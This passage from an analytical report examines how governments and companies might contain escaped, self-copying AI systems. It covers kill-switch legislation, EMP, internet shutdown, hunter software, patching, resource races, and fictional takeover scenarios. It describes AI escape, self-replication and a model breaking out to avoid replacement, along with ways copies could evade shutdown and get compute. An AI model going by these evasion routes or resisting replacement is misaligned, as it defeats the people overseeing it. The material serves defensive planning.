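Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. That is somewhat unfair to this bill, which requires companies to have a working switch and calls for officials to consider gradual measures. These include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures matter because officials would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

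The criticism is right about escaped copies, because the emergency orders go to the company responsible for the model, and that company cannot stop a copy on someone else's hardware. The bill gives no one the power to order a data centre or utility to disconnect a customer. It would probably not cover the agent on leased hardware either, since a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from AI and the developer that licensed the model to it does not control the machines. Semafor also notes that models may copy themselves across the internet or disable the switch. A bill of this kind would be most useful in the hours before a copy leaves the company.

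Congress has not passed the AI kill switch bill, which the official U.S. House of Representatives record lists as H.R. 9917. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it between November's elections and the start of the next Congress in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

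Two related bills deal with reporting. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who joined Lieu in proposing the kill switch, had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. It would force developers to report safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title refers to independent evaluation and reporting, on the same day as Lieu's bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Better reporting could help pursuers start looking for an escaped AI sooner, whether or not Congress creates a power to order shutdowns.

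### Cooperation between states

The UK government rejected a kill switch in September 2026. A British order could bind companies and data centres in Britain but, like an American order, could not reach copies running in other countries.

Gruetzemacher observes that stopping an AI across borders requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. RAND's exercise exposed the danger that governments could blame each other for an attack by an escaped AI. Such a channel would let one government tell the other where the attack came from before that happened. They could also use it to share the addresses of suspected machines, so that local authorities could switch them off.

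Governments would each have reasons to hesitate before cooperating on a shutdown. A list of infected machines can reveal how a government found them and which of its own systems are vulnerable. A government that received a shutdown request might suspect that the other side wanted to disable a competitor's data centre. Shared technical evidence, such as a fingerprint of the copied files, would let the government that received the request check its own machines for copies without handing over control of them.

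Even modest cooperation from a country could determine whether the number of copies there grows or shrinks. In the earlier example with a three-day doubling time, 100 copies in a country that removed a tenth of them a day grew to about 5,100 in a month. The number would shrink if that country shut down more than half the copies within three days of their appearance.

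## Countermeasures with worldwide reach

Switching copies off one building at a time works only if pursuers know which buildings to visit and can get owners or local authorities to help. If copies were doing catastrophic harm from many countries at once, officials might turn to measures that could reach every copy without locating any. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such measures: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing software to fight the AI on the machines it occupies.

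Vermeer chose the three countermeasures because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The paper considers only an AI that threatens the US government's survival or human well-being on a large scale. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complained that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work. The paper finds none of the three reliable.

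### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a wide area by producing a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains how the strongest part of the pulse forms. About 0.1 per cent of the bomb's energy leaves as gamma rays. Those heading downwards hit air molecules, mostly between 20 and 40 kilometres up, and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field turns all these electrons the same way, creating an electric current that sends out a radio pulse much as a transmitting antenna does. The pulse peaks within a few billionths of a second and is over in about a millionth. A slower, weaker part follows and can damage the power grid through long transmission lines.

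The pulse damages a device by inducing a voltage in conductors. At the usual benchmark peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable.

The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion reaches every point on the ground within sight of the explosion, but it is weak across most of that area. At a height of 75 kilometres, which is about the best for a strong pulse, the horizon is about 970 kilometres away and the exposed area is nearly three million square kilometres. Savage and colleagues calculate an example for this height in which the average field is about a tenth of the maximum. A higher explosion exposes more ground to a weaker pulse, and a bigger bomb doesn't necessarily produce a stronger pulse.

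Vermeer estimates that one burst would produce more than 75 per cent of the peak field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts, a tenth of the world's land about 150, and all the world's land about 1,500. The bursts would also have to be spaced out by an unknown interval, because each one ionises the air and the next would work poorly until the air recovered.

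Buildings weaken the pulse further. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, while concrete and masonry protect less. If the field outside a metal-clad building were average for the exposed area, the one-centimetre conductor inside would pick up about 5 volts instead of 500. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. The machines most useful to an escaped AI could therefore be among the most likely to survive, though the pulse could still cut off their electricity by damaging the grid.

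### What the 1962 tests showed

The only direct experience with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion comes from a few American and Soviet tests in 1962. In the American test Starfish Prime, on 9 July, a 1.4-megaton bomb exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse was so much larger than expected that it exceeded the range of many of the instruments. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, it knocked out some 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a microwave link that carried telephone calls from Kauai. Electrons from the explosion stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and this radiation caused at least six satellites to fail over the following months.

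Most of Hawaii's equipment kept working, but it was mostly vacuum tubes and bulky electromechanical relays, which tolerate voltage surges better than modern chips do. The Soviet tests took place over land and damaged long communication and power lines, diesel generators and radar systems. Savage and colleagues conclude that a pulse would probably do more damage today. But they reject the popular belief that every electronic device in a country would fail, and they doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop.

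Experts still disagree about how much of the power grid would fail. Vermeer cites tests by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, which found that shielding and surge protectors can limit the damage. EDTF (2019), a US task force on electromagnetic defence, objected that those tests gave much lower failure rates for the grid's protective relays than earlier tests had, and that the institute had modelled explosions in places that would not produce the strongest fields. Vermeer believes only a real attack could show how much equipment would fail, so a president would have to order one without knowing whether it would work.

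### Harm, retaliation and the case against a pulse

The pulse would kill almost nobody directly. *America's Vulnerability to a Different Nuclear Threat*, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, describes how failures in transport, computers and communications would interrupt supplies of food and water and disrupt health care within about a week. Millions of people could suffer, and recovery could take years. The think tank was arguing for stronger defences against an attack on one country. An attack on an escaped AI would cause this damage in many countries at once, leaving few able to send help.

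Other nuclear powers would also detect the American missiles. Vermeer warns that without prior communication the launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and that even partner nations might respond in kind. Convincing them that it was not an attack would take time and require their agreement, and much of the measure's appeal is that the United States could carry it out alone.

A pulse has one advantage over deleting copies, which is that it can destroy the hardware they run on. If it permanently destroyed 90 per cent of the machines that could run the AI, the surviving copies would have few machines to spread to until somebody replaced the hardware. But some machines would only need restarting, and copies stored on their disks could then run again. The pursuers would also lose many of their own computers and much of their communications.

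A pulse would therefore be worthwhile only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. Vermeer doubts that this and the other conditions could all hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power there instead.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading to new machines and coordinating with one another, though it would not destroy any copies. Vermeer considers attacks on the internet's routing, its naming system and its physical connections.

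The internet is made up of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, carry traffic between most of the others. If these providers all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, even though every cable still worked.

To do this, the US government would need to control almost all the Tier 1 providers at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably outside the United States. There is no official list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the withdrawals and might reverse them automatically. An AI that controlled machines in several smaller networks might also set up routes between them that avoided the large providers.

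A newer security system, BGPsec, offers a more central target. Networks that use it check digital certificates before they accept a route, and the certificates depend on five regional registries. Whoever controlled the registries' keys could revoke the certificates of the large networks, and other networks using BGPsec would then reject their routes. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security initiative, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version. If more networks adopt it, this kind of shutdown will become easier for both governments and attackers.

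The naming system is easier for the United States to reach. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at its top. Nine of the organisations are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world, and many other computers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day.

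Shutting down the domain name system would disrupt people more than the AI. Few people know the numerical address of their bank's website, but a copy could keep a list of the addresses it needs. A million addresses, at four bytes each, take up four megabytes, which is tiny next to the model's weights. Capturing domain names worked against the Conficker worm's author because the worm looked up names to get its instructions, which a copy with stored addresses would not need to do.

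Cutting physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Networks meet at more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, and over 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. The cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Traffic is heavily concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. According to one 2016 estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia.

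Some connections would survive even a very successful attack. Large technology companies link their networks privately and own some cables, countries have internal networks, and satellites would still work. A single satellite link carrying 100 megabits a second could send the 54-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests about 20 times a day. Messages between copies are far smaller and could get through on much slower links. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

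Even a partial shutdown of the internet would disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories and power stations. Copies of the AI would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet. Vermeer considers the domain name system the most feasible target but doubts that losing it would hold back a capable AI.

### Software that hunts copies

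Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three options but also highly speculative. The paper describes two designs. One would crowd the AI out by taking over the machines it needs, and the other would find and remove its copies.

The crowding software, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread by itself and fill each machine with useless calculations. The idea came from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist. The software resembles malicious programs that secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Because it competes for machines, it would not need to recognise the AI. By occupying a machine before a copy of the AI arrived, it could have much the same effect as securing that machine.

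The owners of those machines would also lose the use of them, and the AI might remove the software. Vermeer suggests building in an off-switch so that people could remove the software after the crisis, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. A government desperate enough to release such software might leave the switch out and accept a lasting nuisance.

Vermeer's "hunter/killer AI" would have a harder job. It would have to get into a machine, find out whether a copy was running there, remove it and move on to the next, against an opponent that could adapt.

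How quickly hunters can remove an escaped AI depends largely on how many machines they have to check. Suppose the AI can use 10,000 machines, its copies double every 2.4 hours, and a hunter needs five minutes per machine. A hundred hunters checking the machines repeatedly would take 8.3 hours per pass. A new copy would last about 4.2 hours on average and make 1.2 more copies before being found, so the population would keep growing. With 150 hunters, each copy would make only about 0.8 more, and the population would die out. But if the hunters didn't know which machines the AI could use and had to search a million, a hundred times as many hunters would be needed.

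That calculation assumes the hunters can always get into a machine. Owners could give them access in advance, as companies already do with security software. In the United States, a court can also authorise access, as when the Justice Department used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers. Abroad, an uninvited hunter would be hard to tell from a cyberattack. The AI might also close the flaw it used to enter a machine, locking out any hunter that relied on the same flaw.

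If the copies use an open-weight model, pursuers who identified them by their files would also delete the work of legitimate users. The pursuers would need evidence of what a copy was doing, such as attacking other machines. They could gather some of this evidence with decoys, which are fake servers or passwords that no legitimate user has reason to touch. In experiments, AI attackers spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys.

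Open-weight models also give pursuers an advantage, because they could download the same model and search for text that made it stop or reveal itself. They could then plant that text where copies would read it. Finding such text can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, which would be impossible during a brief encounter with a copy but easy in a laboratory. The text might stop working once the copies had retrained themselves or begun to filter what they read.

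### Whether the hunters would stay under control

A hunter that spreads by itself could become a second escaped AI. Vermeer notes that humans may be unable to control a hunter that is independent enough to beat an unconstrained opponent. For example, a hunter that asks permission before each deletion will be slow, and one that can rewrite its own methods may stop following its instructions.

The more machines a hunter visited, the more damage its errors would do. One that crashed one in every 10,000 machines would crash a thousand if it visited ten million, some of them perhaps in hospitals. Welchia, the worm released to remove Blaster, disrupted networks just by searching too fast. An AI hunter could make subtler mistakes, such as adopting the attackers' point of view, which Wijk and colleagues caught investigating agents doing.

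Most hunters would probably not need to copy themselves. They could run in the pursuers' own data centres, where people could switch them off, and connect to suspect machines remotely. Vermeer notes that hunters could use whole data centres while the escaped AI scavenged for machines, which might make up for the restrictions on them. The main drawback is that remote hunters need a working network. Vermeer proposes using hunters first, then a partial internet shutdown, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. During the shutdown, pursuers would have to keep some connections open for the hunters, and the escaped AI might use those too.

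Defensive AI is still some way from filling this role. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes commercial systems that can spot suspicious behaviour on a customer's network, investigate it, isolate the affected machine and repair it. These systems perform many of a hunter's tasks, but with the owner's permission. The survey also reports that defensive agents may perform poorly when signals are sparse or noisy, and that current systems lack safeguards to limit escalation when agents interact. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on using AI to test and strengthen networks, notes that defensive agents mostly work in simplified simulations or follow set procedures when an alarm goes off.

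*Option control*, an essay on AI takeover, examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one from gaining a decisive advantage. If so, an AI sent to hunt the escaped system would fail if it were weak enough for people to control, and one strong enough to succeed might be as dangerous as its target. The hypothesis has little bearing on systems like those in the 2026 incidents, because human responders stopped them with ordinary tools once they understood what was happening.

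### When a partial success is enough

Vermeer judges the shutdown options mainly by whether they would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating. But a measure that only slows copying can still determine whether containment succeeds if other people are removing copies at the same time.

Suppose 5,000 copies are running, their number would double every three days if left alone, and pursuers can remove 1,000 a day. The pursuers can shrink the population only if it is below about 4,300 copies, so it would grow to about 21,000 in two weeks. If a partial internet shutdown slowed copying by a fifth, that threshold would rise to about 5,400, and the pursuers would remove every copy in about two weeks.

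The shutdown must slow the AI more than it slows the pursuers. If it also cut their removals by a fifth, the limit would stay at about 4,300, and they would still lose. If it halved their removals, the limit would fall to about 2,700, and they would be worse off than before. Pursuers therefore need radios, private lines or another way to coordinate before anyone turns off the internet.

Splitting the population could help even without removing any copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, where copies succeed more often in larger groups, a population above 463 grows and a smaller one dies out. If a shutdown divided 2,000 copies into ten isolated groups of 200, every group would be below that threshold. The exact number is only illustrative. Isolated groups also could not warn one another about how the pursuers worked.

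Separation would also let pursuers clear one region at a time. Vermeer suggests that the United States might be able to cut itself off from the rest of the world if all the Tier 1 providers based there withdrew their routes. It could then remove the copies inside its borders without new ones arriving from abroad. To reconnect safely, it would have to secure its machines first or inspect incoming traffic, because copies elsewhere would have kept multiplying.

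A measure that works only briefly is still useful if people are ready to use that time. This supports Vermeer's recommendation that governments and companies plan together before a crisis. With plans in place, many countries could act locally within hours, and nobody would have to rely on a single drastic measure.

### Securing machines in advance

Pursuers do not have to search machines that an escaped AI cannot enter. AI systems can now help secure machines by finding and repairing flaws in software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, autonomous systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 68 per cent. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $152.

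Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody repairs them. Small companies and volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on, and they may receive more reports than they can check.

A software fix protects a computer only after its owner installs it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using. Attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after five days on average. If organisations fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they will have fixed only about 6 per cent after five days. Hospitals and power companies can be slower, because they have to test each update and cannot easily take their systems offline.

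Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, which suggests fixing those first. But these are the flaws that human criminals find worth their effort. An AI that could examine every machine individually might use many flaws that people ignore. Guan and colleagues' program, for example, tried another weakness when one failed.

Partial repairs are less valuable against an AI that can use any flaw left unfixed. Suppose a machine has 20 such flaws, and the owner has an independent 90 per cent chance of fixing each one. The chance that all 20 are fixed is about 12 per cent. If the chance for each flaw is 99 per cent, it rises to about 82 per cent. Automatic updates do better than this calculation suggests, because one update often fixes many flaws together. Replacing the passwords and permissions that let one machine control another also matters, because an AI with a valid password doesn't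 need a flaw.

### Hardening against a far more capable system

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, and they propose building defences on those limits. Their example is a one-time pad, a way of encrypting a message with a random key as long as the message itself. To anyone without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so no amount of intelligence can recover the right one.

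An AI could still get the key by deceiving or persuading a person, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve any important action. If a system succeeded with each person 60 per cent of the time, as Yudkowsky did when he played a boxed AI, it would persuade three people in a row about 22 per cent of the time and five about 8 per cent. The real figures could be higher, because an argument that works on one colleague may well work on the next. But each attempt gives somebody a chance to report it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defence is perfect, and aim to make attacks take more time and resources and be easier to notice.

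*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the proposed safeguards are strong enough. People have already defeated several of them. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers that had no internet connection. The reply also argues that hardening could take years, which would be too long if AI improved quickly. The task would cover weapons, water, food, power stations and self-driving cars, and an AI that made new scientific discoveries might attack in ways nobody had prepared for. The reply still supports the work because success would protect people no matter who released the AI, including someone using an open-weight model.

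The objections are strongest against the hope of preventing all catastrophic harm. Physical limits help more with the narrower task of stopping an AI from copying itself. The reply's point that an attacker may need very little bandwidth is true for stealing a password or sending a command, but a copy needs gigabytes of weights and a chip with enough memory to run them. Stuxnet could cross into an isolated network because it was small and did not need powerful hardware at the other end.

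Defenders could secure the machines that can run capable models before turning to the billions of other devices. Most of those machines belong to companies that can afford good security, and these companies could fix flaws and restrict large data transfers in and out. These measures would not stop small models on household devices or any copy whose owner wanted to run it.

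## Whether the escaped system's lead grows or shrinks

Some copies may survive the first pursuit, perhaps on a network nobody searched or in a country that refused to help. The contest can go on for years, and its outcome depends less on the number of copies than on how capable they are and what they can afford. An escaped AI that was among the best models when it left may be badly out of date a year later, or it may have replaced itself with something better.

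The pursuers of an escaped AI would use AI companies' models and chips, so its lead would grow only if it improved faster than those companies did.

### Keeping pace with the industry

Suppose an escaped AI multiplies its computing power by f each year, while the world multiplies its total by w. If the AI starts with a share s₀ of the total, its share after t years is

s₀ × (f/w)ᵗ

so it keeps pace only if f is at least as large as w. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the world's total should grow at roughly the same rate. The table shows what would happen to an escaped AI that started with 1 per cent.

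| Yearly growth of the AI's computing power | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| 2-fold | 0.8% | 0.64% | 0.51% |
| 2.5-fold | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4-fold | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.1% |

A 1 per cent share is very large for an AI in hiding. For every ten million H100s' worth of computing power in the world, that share is 100,000 chips, which would cost about $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year to rent. To keep its share as the world's computing power grows, the AI would need $5.5 billion to $8.8 billion the following year at the same prices.

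An escaped AI that stays on the same machines also falls behind as others get newer chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though it expects that pace to slow. An escaped AI that began that year with 1 per cent of this capacity and kept the same machines would have ended it with about 0.2 per cent.

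A small population of copies can grow faster than the industry for a while. In the earlier example, the copy that earned $50 a day and paid $36 in rent could afford a second machine after 18 days. If the copies kept doubling at that pace, they would go from one chip to 100,000 in about ten months. But by then they would need to earn $5 million a day, and they would probably run short of income or attract an investigation long before that.

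### The cost of a better model

An escaped AI also needs computing power to improve itself. Training a model with 27 billion weights on ten trillion tokens would take one A100 about 500 years. At $1 to $2 an hour, that comes to between $4.4 million and $8.8 million, however many chips share the work. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, which is slow when they are spread across different hosts. The resulting model might be no better than one the AI could have downloaded for free.

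Training an existing model further is far cheaper. Doing so on ten billion tokens, a thousandth as many, would cost $4,400 to $8,800. An escaped AI could therefore afford to specialise in hiding or fraud long before it could afford to compete with the companies at building new models.

The escaped AI could also benefit from other developers' progress by switching to each new open-weight model. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so the AI would stay some months behind without doing any research. In the Palisade tests, agents built on Claude and GPT made a simple version of this switch by installing Qwen and passing on their instructions.

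Stealing a closed model's weights would narrow the gap further if the AI could run the model. A model with ten trillion weights, at one byte each, would need about 20 servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. If each server passed 32 kilobytes per token to the next, a link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second, so an ordinary data-centre network might be enough. At the H100 prices used earlier, the servers would cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000 a day. A successful criminal enterprise could afford that, but the operation would be hard to hide from the company renting out the servers.

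Downloading and theft let an escaped AI catch up, but they can't put it ahead, because they only give it what somebody else has already built. To overtake the companies, it would have to make better use of the same model or improve it faster than they do. Its one advantage here is that it doesn't need anyone's permission. A company may test a new version for weeks before using it widely, while an escaped AI could adopt a change the same day. But if the change broke its copies, it would have no staff to repair them.

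### The 2024 debate

People interested in AI safety debated this question on the forum LessWrong in 2024. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024), who works at a French AI safety centre, thought an AI able to pay for itself, hide and adapt would be "beyond the point of no return". Segerie treated income as the main condition. If a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI can reliably earn that much, its copies multiply until something limits them, and then persist like an endemic disease.

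Segerie expected the danger to grow through selection. Copies that avoid deletion leave more successors, so later copies should be better at surviving, and their goals may also shift towards survival. Segerie pointed to a computer simulation of evolution in which organisms came to play dead to avoid elimination. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 per cent if an AI could hide successfully and resist shutdown, and proposed agreeing a non-proliferation treaty before such an AI existed.

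Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took the opposite view, arguing that escaped AIs would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to dodge attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies despite having far less computing power, and if they spent large sums they would also have to fool the police. Ngo worried more about the millions of models that people would deliberately put to work, some of them on AI research. He made an exception for superintelligences, which he thought could do all of this.

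Ngo compared escaped AIs to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. He argued that the smaller programme would fall further behind, and that governments with the will to stop the main race could deal with the smaller programme too. He also thought evolution was very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie accepted this, but expected people to do much of the designing. Open-source developers would keep making models smaller and easier to run, and escaped copies could use the results. This is a better argument than one based on natural selection, because it doesn't require the copies to improve anything themselves.

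Another participant argued more narrowly that AIs of roughly human ability could be hard to eliminate even if they never caught up. Shops and cloud companies around the world sell or rent untracked chips, and another commenter had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without an identity check. But the participant who made this argument did not expect escaped AIs to get even 5 per cent of the world's chips, and thought their position would worsen as governments handled newer chips more carefully. On this view, an escaped AI would survive while its lead shrank, which seems the most likely result for a system of about today's ability.

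A commenter on Segerie's post expected companies running such AIs for profit to push prices down, as described earlier, and so eliminate most of what escaped AIs could earn. The commenter was not reassured, because the companies would themselves be building AIs that copy and adjust themselves, with no obvious point at which anyone would stop them.

Others doubted that people would try very hard to remove escaped AIs that did no obvious harm. One of them knew of no law in any country against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law, and put the chance of a determined effort to shut them all down at around 60 per cent. Some owners of infected computers and some internet providers left the Conficker worm alone for years, which gives this doubt some support.

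### If the companies slow down

The argument that the escaped system's lead will shrink depends on the companies continuing to improve their models. They might stop, by agreement or under government orders, if they found that they could not control what they were building, and an escape would be more likely in that situation.

Suppose an escaped AI is 12 months behind the leading companies and improves at a quarter of their speed. If the companies continue at that speed, it falls nine months further behind every year. If they pause, it catches up in four years, or in two if it improves at half their earlier speed.

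One participant in the debate argued that escaped AIs could make a slowdown harder, because companies, unlike escaped AIs, need human employees and so are easier to track and shut down. Ngo replied that if people could coordinate on a big slowdown, he expected they could also coordinate on throttling escaped AIs. The participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought that cutting escaped AIs off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. The participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. Cutting them off completely probably would be harder, but a pause only requires keeping the escaped AI so short of chips that it cannot catch up before the pause ends.

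A pause would also cut off much of the escaped AI's own progress. If it had been improving mainly by downloading or stealing new models, it would soon run out of new ones to take. The political danger may be greater than the technical one, since any company that wanted to resume could argue that it had to stay ahead of an enemy that had not stopped.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In a 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect the side with more resources to stay ahead. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people control the rest, divided into 99 groups that are each as well equipped as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, and do it equally well, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI. Together, people would then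 keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

The argument depends on people having AI systems that are as capable as the hostile one and do what people want. Christiano recognised that it could fail if such systems were hard to build. This is a pressing problem for anyone pursuing an escaped AI, because the best system available for the pursuit may be another copy of the same model. Pursuers who use a weaker model they trust give up part of their advantage, while those who use the stronger one have to spend time checking its work.

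Pursuers can't copy everything an escaped AI does. The AI can break into a thousand servers in one night, while police need a warrant and a company that stole chips would be prosecuted. Pursuers also have to avoid crashing hospital computers, and several governments may have to agree before anyone acts.

Most of the world's computing power would also be busy with other work. If the pursuers put 5 per cent of their 99 per cent share into defence, and legal limits and safety checks halve what it achieves, their advantage drops from 99 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. If they put in only 2 per cent, the two sides are roughly level. The figures are invented, but the amount of computing power people are willing to commit to defence could easily matter more than the amount they own.

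Some things the pursuers do are just as hard for the AI to copy. They can order new chips from the factory, ask a court to freeze an account, and publicly explain how the AI gets into machines. They also don't have to put any effort into hiding. In slow contests over money and chips, these advantages probably outweigh the restrictions on the pursuers, at least once governments take the problem seriously.

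Christiano's argument concerns shares of influence over the long-run future, not how much damage an AI could do. An AI with 1 per cent of the resources might still do a great deal of harm, because it needs to find only one badly defended hospital among all those the defenders have to protect.

### Building a successor

An escaped AI could try to keep up with AI companies by training a more capable successor, but the successor might have different goals. Companies cannot yet reliably train a model to have the goals they intend, and the escaped AI would have less computing power than they do to check its successor's goals. An AI that understood this risk and cared about its present goals might decide not to build a successor, and so fall behind.

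How much this limits an AI depends on where its goals are. If they come mostly from written instructions, as in the Palisade chain, the AI can give the same text to a better model. The new model might refuse or interpret the text differently, but the AI could test for that with little effort before switching. If its goals come from training and are stored in its weights, replacing the weights would replace the goals too. Stealing a company's newest model would then give the AI a competitor with whatever goals the company had managed to train into it.

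An AI can improve somewhat without changing its weights or building a successor, by running more copies, writing better software for them or collecting more passwords. These gains may not be enough to match a company that releases a much stronger model every few months.

Also, the alignment problem restrains only an AI that takes it seriously. Some of the many copies may alter themselves carelessly, and if the changes happen to make them more capable, they could outgrow the cautious ones. The escaped population would then keep improving while its goals became harder to predict. It might also be less united, which would help the pursuers, since copies with different goals have less reason to share money or warn one another.

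### What the scenarios assume

Several writers have worked through such contests in fiction. Their stories let readers see which assumption produces which ending, but they are not evidence about what will happen.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project in which a US company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly strong models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In the variation, somebody releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model in mid-2026. About 100,000 escaped AIs are running by November 2026 and about a million by the following April, doubling roughly every six weeks. Nobody has reported anything like this in the real 2026.

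Most of these fictional AIs have human backers. About 70 per cent exist to earn money, usually for whoever launched them, and another 20 per cent wage cyberwarfare with state resources. Only 3 per cent have destructive goals, partly because governments target those AIs first. The AIs can fine-tune themselves and write better agent software, but they remain well behind the companies.

In the scenario, the escaped AIs catch up because Agent-2's weights leak. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the United States responds by letting Agent-2 run cyberattacks on its own. Some instances rent cloud servers, and somebody at a provider notices an unusually large model, copies the weights and sells them instead of calling the authorities. Within a month, anyone with enough chips can run Agent-2, and most of the escaped AIs have switched to it. Without the theft and the careless deployment, they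 would have stayed at the level of the open-weight models.

The story ends with two balanced blocs of countries sharing power under a treaty. Constant attacks by escaped AIs give governments a reason to cooperate, and the threat from Agent-4 forces the superpowers to work together earlier. But it is just as easy to imagine the attacks making governments suspect each other, as the officials in RAND's exercise did.

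Four other works of fiction start from different assumptions: *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, and *AI and Leviathan*.

| Scenario | Do people notice the escape? | How the AI gains strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | A copy still inside the company keeps improving | The AI defeats humanity with engineered diseases |
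| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes | Scams, threats and attacks on infrastructure | The AI presents demands to the US president |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | No | It takes over a billion devices and retrains itself on them | Humanity is gone within about a month |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | It improves little, because data and chips are scarce | The internet splits up and strong states adapt |

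In both stories where the AI wins outright, people don't notice the escape and the AI has a huge supply of computing power. In one, that power comes from the AI company, which is plausible because AI companies have the chips and METR found that agents inside them could probably start a small unauthorised operation. In the other, it comes from a billion hacked devices, which is much harder to believe. Running a model across household devices is very slow, and training one on them would be far harder.

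A companion sketch to the *Rogue Replication Timeline* considers what would happen if Agent-4 broke out in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it, and OpenBrain noticed. The AI would probably lie low while it built Agent-5 outside the company's data centres, to avoid provoking a drastic response such as a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. OpenBrain would probably send modified copies of Agent-4 after it. Unlike the weaker escaped AIs, Agent-4 can build its own successor, so the outcome depends on whether it finishes Agent-5 before people agree on a response.

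The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version of the original story in which Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight". It also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. Easier alignment could help either side, since the company could trust its hunters more and Agent-4 could trust its successor more.

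### Why companies lowered the priority of replication

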